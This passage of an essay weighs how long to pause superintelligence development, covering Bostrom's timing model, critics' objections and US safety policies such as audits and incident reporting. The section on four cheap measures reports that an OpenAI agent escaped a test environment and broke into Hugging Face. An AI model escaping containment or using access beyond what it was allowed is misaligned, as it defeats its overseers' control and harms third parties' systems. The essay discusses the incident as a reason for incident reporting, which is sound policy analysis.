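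In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive now, so the harm from delay grows as they die. Häggström writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. Bostrom had already considered this view in 2003, although the two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. If nobody alive today could expect to benefit from settling space, he wrote then, extinction would mainly deprive each of us of about 40 years of life, a loss in the same range as those from poverty and disease. But if some of us had even a small chance of living for billions of years, speed would matter as well as safety, because the technology would have to arrive before we died.

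### A rule for waiting

The simplest timing model in Bostrom's 2026 paper implies a rule for when to stop waiting. The comparison here with an impersonal view uses illustrative numbers that are not Bostrom's.

Suppose people can launch superintelligence whenever they like, and a failed launch kills everyone. Safety research lowers the risk of failure at a yearly rate *k*, so a risk that starts at *p*₀ is *p*₀*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> after *t* years. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, so they live another 1/*m*₁ years on average after a successful launch.

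If they launch when the risk is *p*, they can expect (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ more years. For each extra year they wait, they gain one year of ordinary life and another *kp*/*m*₁ years because the launch becomes safer. They lose *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years because some of them die before the launch. They should stop waiting when the gains equal the loss:

1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

which gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

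With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.2, existing people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 10.8%. They should accept a risk of up to 97% if the only alternative is never launching, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether they can wait.

For an impersonal view, suppose all that matters is whether humanity survives. Waiting then costs only the background risk of extinction, *b*, which the launch would remove. Each year of waiting gains *kp* and loses *b*(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when

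*p* = *b*/(*b* + *k*)

If *b* is 0.1% a year, this is about 0.5%. The time to get from *p*₀ to the chosen level *p* is ln(*p*₀/*p*)/*k*.

| What counts | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 10.8% | 7.7 years | None |
| Humanity's survival | 0.5% | 23 years | 11.5 years |

If both people believe the risk is 50%, they agree that nobody should launch for the next 7.7 years, and they start to disagree after that. If both believe it is 5%, they disagree about whether to pause at all.

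Estimates of the risk affect how long a pause people want about as much as their ethical views do. When someone who counts only the living raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 50%, she goes from wanting no pause to wanting one of nearly eight years. The same change adds 11.5 years to the pause that someone with the impersonal view wants. It is also hard to infer people's risk estimates from the pause they want, because someone with the impersonal view who thinks the risk is 5% wants a longer pause than someone who counts only the living and thinks it is 50%.

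The recommended wait also depends on the background risk. If that is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the impersonal view recommends launching once the risk from launching falls to 4.8%. From a starting risk of 5%, that takes only three months, so the two people almost agree.

A death rate of one in forty also overstates how many people will die soon. It implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but about 62 million people actually die each year (170,000 a day). At the lower rate, existing people should launch once the risk falls to about 3.4%, so from a starting risk of 5% they should wait two years instead of launching immediately. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so for long waits the best threshold is between 3.4% and 10.8%.

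### What changes the date

Bostrom adds several complications to this model, and most of them change the best launch date by a few years. The table shows their effect when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
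| Extra years of life are worth less the more a person has | 8.4 years |

Discounting usually favours waiting because most of the benefit of a launch comes far in the future, while the risk of dying from it is immediate. But if life after a launch would be much better, an impatient person also wants that better life to begin soon. If life would be twice as good, a higher discount rate makes the best wait shorter.

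The last row describes someone fairly cautious about risking her life, yet when she launches after 8.4 years, there is about a 20% chance that everyone will die. If safety research cut the risk by 50% a year, she would wait less than four years and launch when the risk was about 4%. The pace of research therefore affects the final risk much more than her caution does.

The best wait is short if research is very fast or very slow. In the simplest version of the model, with a starting risk of 80%, people should wait about 14 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. If it falls by 90% a year, the risk is low enough to launch after two years. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, they should launch at once, because they would die of old age before waiting reduced the risk much. A total utilitarian would find this result perverse, because she thinks slow progress is a reason to wait longer.

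### Build quickly, then wait

Safety research will probably proceed at an uneven rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can't test a system before it is built. After that, they could study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a few months of very fast progress, then a slower year, and then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

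In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% over the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If a system starts with a 20% risk, its risk drops to 14% in under four months and 10.5% after 1.3 years, but five more years lower it only to about 8%. With discounting and moderate caution, the best pause is 1.3 years for this system and 6.3 years for one that starts at 80%.

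Bostrom then lets people choose how quickly to develop AGI. Suppose it would normally take ten years, and the risk today is 20%. In one scenario, they should develop it as fast as they can and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If they could develop it instantly, they would launch 8.7 years earlier than by default, even with the pause.

The first half of that advice is much riskier than the second. Suppose people rush to AGI, but competition then prevents them from pausing, so they launch with a 20% risk. If they had taken the usual ten years, with the risk falling by 5% a year, they would have launched with a 12% risk even without a pause. Someone who doubts that companies would pause before launching therefore has good reason to want them to go slowly now.

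Bostrom warns that nobody controls the whole timetable and that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He also thinks the time before AGI exists may be harder to change than the time between building it and using it widely.

### Complaints about delay

Supporters and opponents of a pause can both say they are trying to save lives. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that people harmed by a disease only miss out on a benefit when medical progress is delayed, since the harm comes from the disease. Another replies that if someone held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop her from saving your life, you would say he had harmed you. On this view, a government that forbids AI companies to develop cures harms the patients who die without them.

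So it matters to a deontologist who is pausing. A company that delays its own launch is like a surgeon who decides not to operate, while a government that bans all launches is more like the man with the gun. But the surgeon isn't endangering anyone else. If her operation had a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital, most people would think the police could stop her, even though her patient would die. A deontologist can support a ban on the same grounds, as long as the launch is that dangerous.

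Contractualists have to consider people who stand to lose very different amounts, such as a man who can expect to live another 8 years and a girl who can expect another 60. If we apply the waiting rule to each separately, he should want to launch when the risk falls to 38%, and she should want to wait until it is about 7%. At any risk in between, he has a complaint if we wait and she has one if we launch. I think her complaint is stronger, since she would lose far more from a failed launch, but he could fairly reply that he is much more likely than she is to die while waiting.

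A prioritarian has to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom thinks prioritarians should usually want an earlier AI launch, partly because people who are old or sick may not survive a delay. He rejects the idea that the young are worse off because they have had fewer years so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, and there is only one dose. Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a better claim just for being younger. A prioritarian who thinks what matters is reaching about seventy would instead want a longer pause, since most old people have already reached that age.

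Caring about relatives doesn't clearly favor an earlier or later launch either. A grandmother might want to delay it for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want to hurry it for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Häggström and other critics

Häggström thinks this way of counting leaves out much of what people want. For example, he cares about future generations, and the model gives that no weight. He couldn't support the paternalism of taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people a chance of a much longer life, on the theory that they are confused about what they really want.

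Häggström also thinks the paper's author should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first, even if he doesn't personally endorse its conclusions.

In the comments on Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the related complaint that, in the comparison with risky surgery, a planner who adds up everyone's years of life seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient gets the final say, and that working out the trade-offs can help him choose. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't explain how eight billion people could make the choice together.

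Another commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. He supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait 8 months, and they can expect to live about 1,120 more years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and could expect to live about 1,008 more. The extra delay would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

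The delay changes so much because the gains and losses from waiting longer are equal at the best time and stay close for some years afterwards, so even a weak concern for the future can justify several more years of waiting. The same commenter, who rebuilt the model, also found that one of the waits in Bostrom's table should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3, though this doesn't affect the general pattern.

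The model also assumes that the worst possible result is death. One commenter thinks there is quite likely to be a near miss in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good, the threshold in the waiting rule halves, from 10.8% to 5.4%. Someone with a suffering-focused view might set the threshold far lower, because she may care more about preventing such a future than about reaching a good one.

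### How a pause can fail

A perfectly designed pause may be much better than the one a government would impose. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help most. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people may stop listening to them. Campaigning for a pause could also make AI safety a partisan issue, push a few supporters towards violence, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

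Other problems arise when only some people pause. AI development could move to countries with weaker rules or to secret laboratories. A law that exempts national security could shift it from companies to armies, with less public scrutiny and more attention to weapons. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. Strict enforcement would make cheating harder, but it could concentrate power.

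A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If people stop training large models but computer chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. For example, if the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, a company could train its next model with nearly six times as much computing power after a five-year pause. Society would also have had less practice living with models of intermediate ability.

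Finally, a pause meant to be temporary might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each year, the people in charge might decide that next year would be better, especially if they were neither old nor ill. One commenter wondered whether the timing model has the same flaw, since people who use it today and get a three-year wait might get another three-year wait next year. Under the simple waiting rule, people launch once the risk falls to a certain level, so the remaining wait gets shorter each year as long as safety research keeps working.

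Another commenter on Bostrom's paper thinks that many of these just describe a failed pause. A successful one would cover chips and algorithms too, and would end when people around the world agreed to end it. He also points out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without running a totalitarian world state, and thinks large data centres are no harder to control at present.

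A bad pause doesn't show that a good one would be bad, but a legislator voting for a pause can't be sure which she will get. Suppose a good pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, while a bad one would raise it to 25%. She should vote for it on safety grounds only if she thinks it has more than a one in three chance of going well. Two legislators with the same ethical views could easily disagree about that chance.

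The dangers also depend on who is pausing. A company with a lead can use some of it for extra safety work. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy or military exemptions. An international ban can last longer still, but if it works, nobody anywhere can continue the research, so a mistaken ban would be harder to escape. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to stop large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

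### From a few weeks to an unlimited ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want one of the longest pauses. According to Bostrom, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities needed to build it, and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date. Bostrom adds that they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

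People can support a pause this long without being total utilitarians. Bostrom's simplest timing model counts only people alive now, yet if the starting risk is 99% and falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. With a discount rate of 3%, it is 97 years. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism could therefore accept Bostrom's model and still support something close to their ban, so his main disagreement with them could be about facts.

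The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets conditions instead of a date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The second condition resembles the consent that Häggström asks for. The length of the ban would depend mostly on what scientists would call safe. If they all agreed that the risk of extinction was 10%, launching would be right under the waiting rule for people alive now, but very few of them would call that risk safe.

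In September 2026, two months after AI company employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for an extra year or two. With *k* = 0.2, two years would cut the risk by about a third. For people alive now, a delay of one to two years is best if the initial risk is between about 13% and 16%. If the initial risk is 5%, someone who counts only the living would prefer a delay of less than a year, while someone with the impersonal view in the table would prefer about 11 years. Both could still support Amodei's proposal, though not as their first choice, if the only alternatives were no delay and a permanent ban.

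OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their own training in 2026, so far only for weeks. If safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate of 20% a year, a month's pause lowers a 10% risk only to about 9.8%, a change hardly worth arguing about on any ethical view. A short pause can do much more if it gives engineers time to fix a particular fault. Even without a rule for how long to wait, a deontologist can say that a company shouldn't keep running a system it has just found to be dangerous.

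### Stopping when a test fails

A fixed date is a poor way to end a pause if we don't know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this uncertainty by supposing that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they lower its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

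Before a single test of this kind, the average risk is 50%. If we ignore safety progress between tests, a failure raises our estimate to about 80% and a pass lowers it to about 20%. At 80%, the man with 8 years to live, the girl with 60, and a total utilitarian should all want to wait. Most deontologists and contractualists would think it reckless to launch. People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate could therefore agree to stop after a failed test, provided that waiting would make the system safer.

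They would find it harder to agree on when to start again. After three passes in a row, the estimated risk is about 9%, which is low enough for someone who uses the 10.8% threshold. No number of passes would satisfy someone who wants the risk below 0.5%, because even the safest system in the model starts with a 1% risk. That person would also need further safety research.

Still, most views could support building the ability to stop before anyone knows when they will need it. Bostrom points out that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Somebody needs the authority to halt a training run or a release, and outsiders need a way to check that it has stopped. Competing companies or countries would also have to agree in advance what they will do if one of their systems fails. These preparations don't delay medical advances from AI, and development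 can continue if the tests go well.

There is also some room to compromise on the length of a pause. If the risk starts at 50%, the ideal wait is 7.7 years for people alive now and 23 years on the impersonal view. With a 12-year pause, existing people would lose less than 4% of their life expectancy, and the risk at launch would be 4.5% instead of 10.8%. This would achieve about two-thirds of the improvement in humanity's chance of survival that a 23-year pause would. A strict total utilitarian would still regard the missing third as an enormous loss, so she would accept 12 years only if she couldn't get a longer pause.

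Better medicine could bring the two views' recommendations closer together without either side compromising. Several commenters complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to extend their lives without superintelligence, and one argued that narrower AI tools could provide many of the same benefits. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would make a longer wait reasonable, even for someone who counts only people alive now. If such progress cut the yearly death rate from one in 40 to one in 400, existing people should, under the waiting rule, launch when the risk fell to about 0.9%. From a starting risk of 50%, that would mean waiting about 20 years, compared with 23 on the impersonal view.

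## Which current policies the agreement supports

In the United States, Congress hasn't yet required AI companies to report serious accidents, let alone stop work, and no legislature is about to decide whether a pause should last 20 years or 23. If every ethical view asks for more than governments now do, people can agree on the next step even if they disagree about how far policy should eventually go.

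Suppose the government spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, and three legislators, each for her own moral reasons, think it should spend $2 billion, $5 billion and $8 billion. The argument from direction is that all three will vote for $2 billion, since each wants spending to rise at least that much. The argument also applies to the two legislators who end up giving safety weights of 30 and 70, since both would pass a rule that makes sense at any weight above 20.

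The argument works only if present safeguards fall short of what even the least demanding view requires. Each step towards more safety must also be an improvement even if no further steps follow, which isn't true of safeguards that work only when complete. For example, a pause in only one country may be worse than no pause if its researchers simply move abroad.

### What living Americans would pay for

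The best evidence that governments fall short doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for things like road safety. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

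They then propose a package that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

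Most of these assumptions are cautious. The benefits are over 20 times the cost if we use the department's main figure of $11.8 million instead of the lowest one, a 3% discount rate, and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Counting only Americans alive today, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 points. But AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and on the same figures that part would pay for itself by cutting the risk by one in 50,000. Competent research and policy work on that budget could very likely do so. This supports more spending, but it is much less informative about restrictions on companies, whose main downside is the loss of whatever the companies would otherwise have built.

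In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill makes a similar calculation and gets over $1 trillion. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small trade-offs can be used to value avoiding extinction. That worry is fair for very large risks, but in Shulman and Thornley's calculation each person's risk falls by about one in 18,000 a year. Researchers often ask people what they would pay to avoid a larger risk, one in 10,000.

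The package costs about $120 a year per American, so a contractualist would weigh a modest tax against somebody's death. A deontologist can treat the spending as part of the state's duty to protect its citizens. Neither has to accept cost-benefit analysis as a moral theory to support the package.

Longtermists, who care especially about the distant future, might want much more. Shulman and Thornley describe a government that thinks the loss of future generations would outweigh almost everything else. It might pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. They think no democracy could sustain such policies.

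They also think it would reduce the risk by only a little more, because many of the best measures already pass the ordinary test and measures often make one another less useful. In their example, a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but once the government has halved one, halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

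Longtermism mainly adds a reason to pay for things that hardly help anyone alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough to build extensive refuges. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, a share that rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. So they want longtermists to persuade other citizens, and not to lobby, even in private, for more than those citizens would pay for.

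A total utilitarian may not agree that the extra reduction is small. If the more extreme policy cut the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point, she would count another 10³¹ lives saved. She can still back the ordinary policy because it beats the present one and the extreme one isn't available. One critic raises a different objection, that people can think ending humanity would be especially bad without being longtermists, and that cost-benefit arguments bore most voters.

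### One point of risk for each year

Several people in an online debate about AI discussed a stricter test, under which a year's delay is acceptable only if it cuts the risk of human extinction by at least one percentage point. Someone who counts only people alive now might demand about the same reduction, since a little under 1% of them die each year.

One commenter thought that even someone who used this test should want governments to do far more than they are likely to do. On his estimates of the danger, the test would justify waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability. Meanwhile, people could use weaker systems under tight control, perhaps to prevent some of the deaths that count against delay. The test would also justify a great deal of safety work that causes no delay. He guessed that society had only about a 7% chance of coming close to the response the test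 supports.

The waiting rule gives a similar answer, recommending stronger action, only if we already think the risk is fairly high. If safety research cuts the risk at a continuous rate of 20% a year, each additional year removes at least one percentage point until the risk falls to 5%. The rule therefore recommends waiting about 11.5 years if the risk starts at 50%, and not waiting if it starts at 5%.

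Another participant objected that people who accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year would probably be extinct within a century. The reply was that they needn't keep taking the risk, because once AI has cured ageing, they would have no similar reason to do so. The first commenter accepted that his argument wouldn't support some of the very long pauses that others want.

### Where agreement on direction ends

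The views start to disagree as measures get more expensive. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it isn't worth funding for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost. A total utilitarian would want the United States to fund it even alone.

A fixed budget causes disagreement even over cheap measures, as it did with the plague and AI programmes. Ord puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%, but the risk that one will occur and cause an existential catastrophe at only about 0.1%. Someone who wants to save lives soon may therefore spend the next billion on arms control, while a longtermist spends it on AI.

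Sometimes a policy that serves one aim hinders another, or even the same one. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh looks for measures that would help over the next two or three years and is entirely comfortable with very few. He recommends a joint congressional committee on AGI, and a chip policy that would register who owns advanced AI chips and prepare data centres to run approved models without being able to train new ones. Those preparations would make an agreement with China easier to verify. He is much less sure about banning chip exports. A ban would leave China with less computing power, but it would also encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify. Marsh's doubts are mostly about consequences, so settling which ethical view is right wouldn't remove them.

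People who agree on the direction of a policy may also oppose a step in that direction because of what they expect to follow. Once spending reaches $2 billion, the first of the three legislators will want to stop, but the other two can outvote her and raise it to $5 billion, which she likes less than staying at $1 billion. If she expects this, she may vote against the first increase even though she thinks it's a good idea. An expiry date might reassure her.

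### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists think that people should develop AI faster and that governments mostly get in the way. If they're right, at least one reasonable person already finds the rules too strict, and the argument from direction fails.

Someone may accept all three shared aims and think that faster AI development serves them. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and his administration argued that this would help the country compete with China, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Someone who shares Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government will get the most powerful AI first can argue that slowing down democracies would concentrate power and close off options. Rules can also remain in force after the dangers that led to them have passed, and they can delay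 cures for people who never learn that an earlier cure would have let them live longer.

She can point to a case where the government seems to have gone too far. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for them.

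Her economic evidence is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through taxes on the growth that faster adoption would bring. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating what a few very large companies would pay to hire auditors.

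Most of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it is moral. Suppose the next launch would end almost all death from disease and ageing. At 170,000 deaths a day, a 30-day audit would lead to roughly 5 million deaths. Someone who counts only people alive now should still want the audit if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If the reduction were smaller, they should oppose the audit, as the accelerationist does, while a total utilitarian would probably still want it. Few releases are like that launch, and delaying an ordinary new model by a month would do far less harm.

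### Four cheap measures

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A duty to report incidents would get facts like these to a regulator, who could warn other companies. People can want to know how often things go wrong without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Reporting doesn't delay anything, though it takes staff time, causes some embarrassment, and could help attackers if done carelessly.

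California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later, as Tam explains in *United States*. The federal measures are still proposals. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a voluntary reporting system, while Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants a mandatory one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

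Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring outside audits. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the largest developers will have to hire independent auditors every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. Because the audits are annual, they needn't hold up a release, which should satisfy most people who worry about delay. But an auditor who checks that a company complies with the law isn't necessarily judging whether its models are safe enough to release.

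The White House accord of September 2026 leaves even more open. Trump and the executives who signed it agreed that each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the safeguards, hire an outside evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement is voluntary and names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company could therefore choose an easy test and still keep its promise. Trump backed the accord even though he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Even an administration that wants speed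 will apparently endorse audits if it doesn't have to make them mandatory.

Protecting model weights is the least certain of the four policies. Keeping dangerous models away from thieves seems to reduce the risks of both catastrophe and concentrated power. But Marsh thinks data centres secure enough to resist a hostile state might backfire. Weak security lets outsiders see how far a company has got, and companies that expect rivals to steal their models have less reason to race ahead. With perfect security, a company might build something far more capable than anyone outside realised. Mandatory reports to a regulator could reduce that danger. A deontologist has a further reason to support security, since a company that makes something dangerous seems to owe it to everyone else to lock it up.

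Whistleblower protection places very little burden on a company unless it wants to punish someone. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. An engineer who discovered that her employer had built a secret loyalty into its robots would need such protection.

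Few people think the engineer's promise to keep company secrets obliges her to hide a serious danger to strangers, even though common-sense morality values loyalty to an employer and a deontologist may care about the promise. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine says it has no whistleblower provisions, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the duties that all three states impose.

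Grassley tried to speed his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators support it.

### Who supports them

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people about both their moral outlook and these four measures. Such a survey would be the obvious way to test whether the agreement is real, and it wouldn't be hard to run.

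The closest evidence comes from a comparison of two groups of researchers. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe an "Alignment" camp, whose work expresses mainly utilitarian values, and an "Ethics" camp, which gives priority to people who bear the heaviest burdens. They find that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals. Because the camps also seem to differ in their values, this is better evidence for the convergence argument than a coalition whose members differ only about timing. But the camps are stereotypes, as Bristow and her colleagues stress, and neither represents deontologists or contractualists. The camps also disagreed over the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, although that dispute was about facts as well as values.

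Votes in legislatures are also evidence that people with different ethical views support the same policies. The Illinois audit bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), and those who voted for it are unlikely to all share an ethical theory. But most of the companies that will pay for the audits are based outside Illinois, which made the bill easy to vote for. OpenAI, which will have to comply, endorsed the bill too.

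Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll after the November 2026 elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Someone who wants cheaper electricity and someone who fears human extinction from AI could both give that answer, so the poll doesn't show support for any of the four measures.

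Some coalitions do look like incompletely theorized agreements. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they protect their models and notify the Pentagon of an acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) quotes their different reasons. Banks wants to stop adversaries stealing American technology, and Gillibrand worries that the Pentagon is about to deploy powerful AI without proper guardrails. Banks might therefore lose interest in the bill sooner than Gillibrand if the thefts stopped.

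Another coalition has run into trouble over whether states may require more than federal law does. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act together, and its original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Both versions set a minimum, but only the original also sets a maximum. The argument from direction supports the minimum but doesn't establish where the states should stop.

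### Eight policies and five views

The table gives each view's likely verdict on the four cheap measures and on four more contested policies. The verdicts on the first four are inferred from the views and assume that the measures are competently designed. A column for suffering-focused views would look much the same for those four, at least where the measures make an AI takeover less likely.

| Policy | Total utilitarian | Utilitarian who counts only people alive now | Deontologist | Contractualist | Common-sense morality |
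|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For, as early warning | For, since it delays nothing | For, as a duty to warn | For, as a small burden | For, as with air accidents |
| Outside audits | For, and wants stricter ones | For, if quick | For, as a check on endangering others | For, since the public has the stronger complaint | For, since students don't mark their own exams |
| Protecting model weights | For, unless it speeds up a race | For, unless it speeds up a race | For, as a duty of care | For, on behalf of victims of misuse | For, like locking up a gun |
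| Whistleblower protection | For, to expose hidden risks | For, as cheap safety | For, since promises don't cover hiding danger | For, since silence could cost lives | For, since safety outweighs company loyalty |
| Pause after a failed test | For, until the risk is tiny | For, until the risk is about 10% | For, while the system is known to be dangerous | For, but divided on restarting | For, until someone fixes the fault |
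| Indefinite ban | For a very long wait, but not forever | Against, unless the risk stays extreme | Divided over blocking cures | Divided between old and young | For, while the risk is high |
| Open weights for dangerous models | Depends on attacks helped and stopped | Depends on attacks helped and stopped | Sees domination either way | Probably against | Depends whether it's a knife or a machine gun |
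| Single international project | For, if it lowers the total risk | For, if it lowers the total risk | Against, if absolutist about domination | Depends on the realistic alternative | Wary, except in an emergency |
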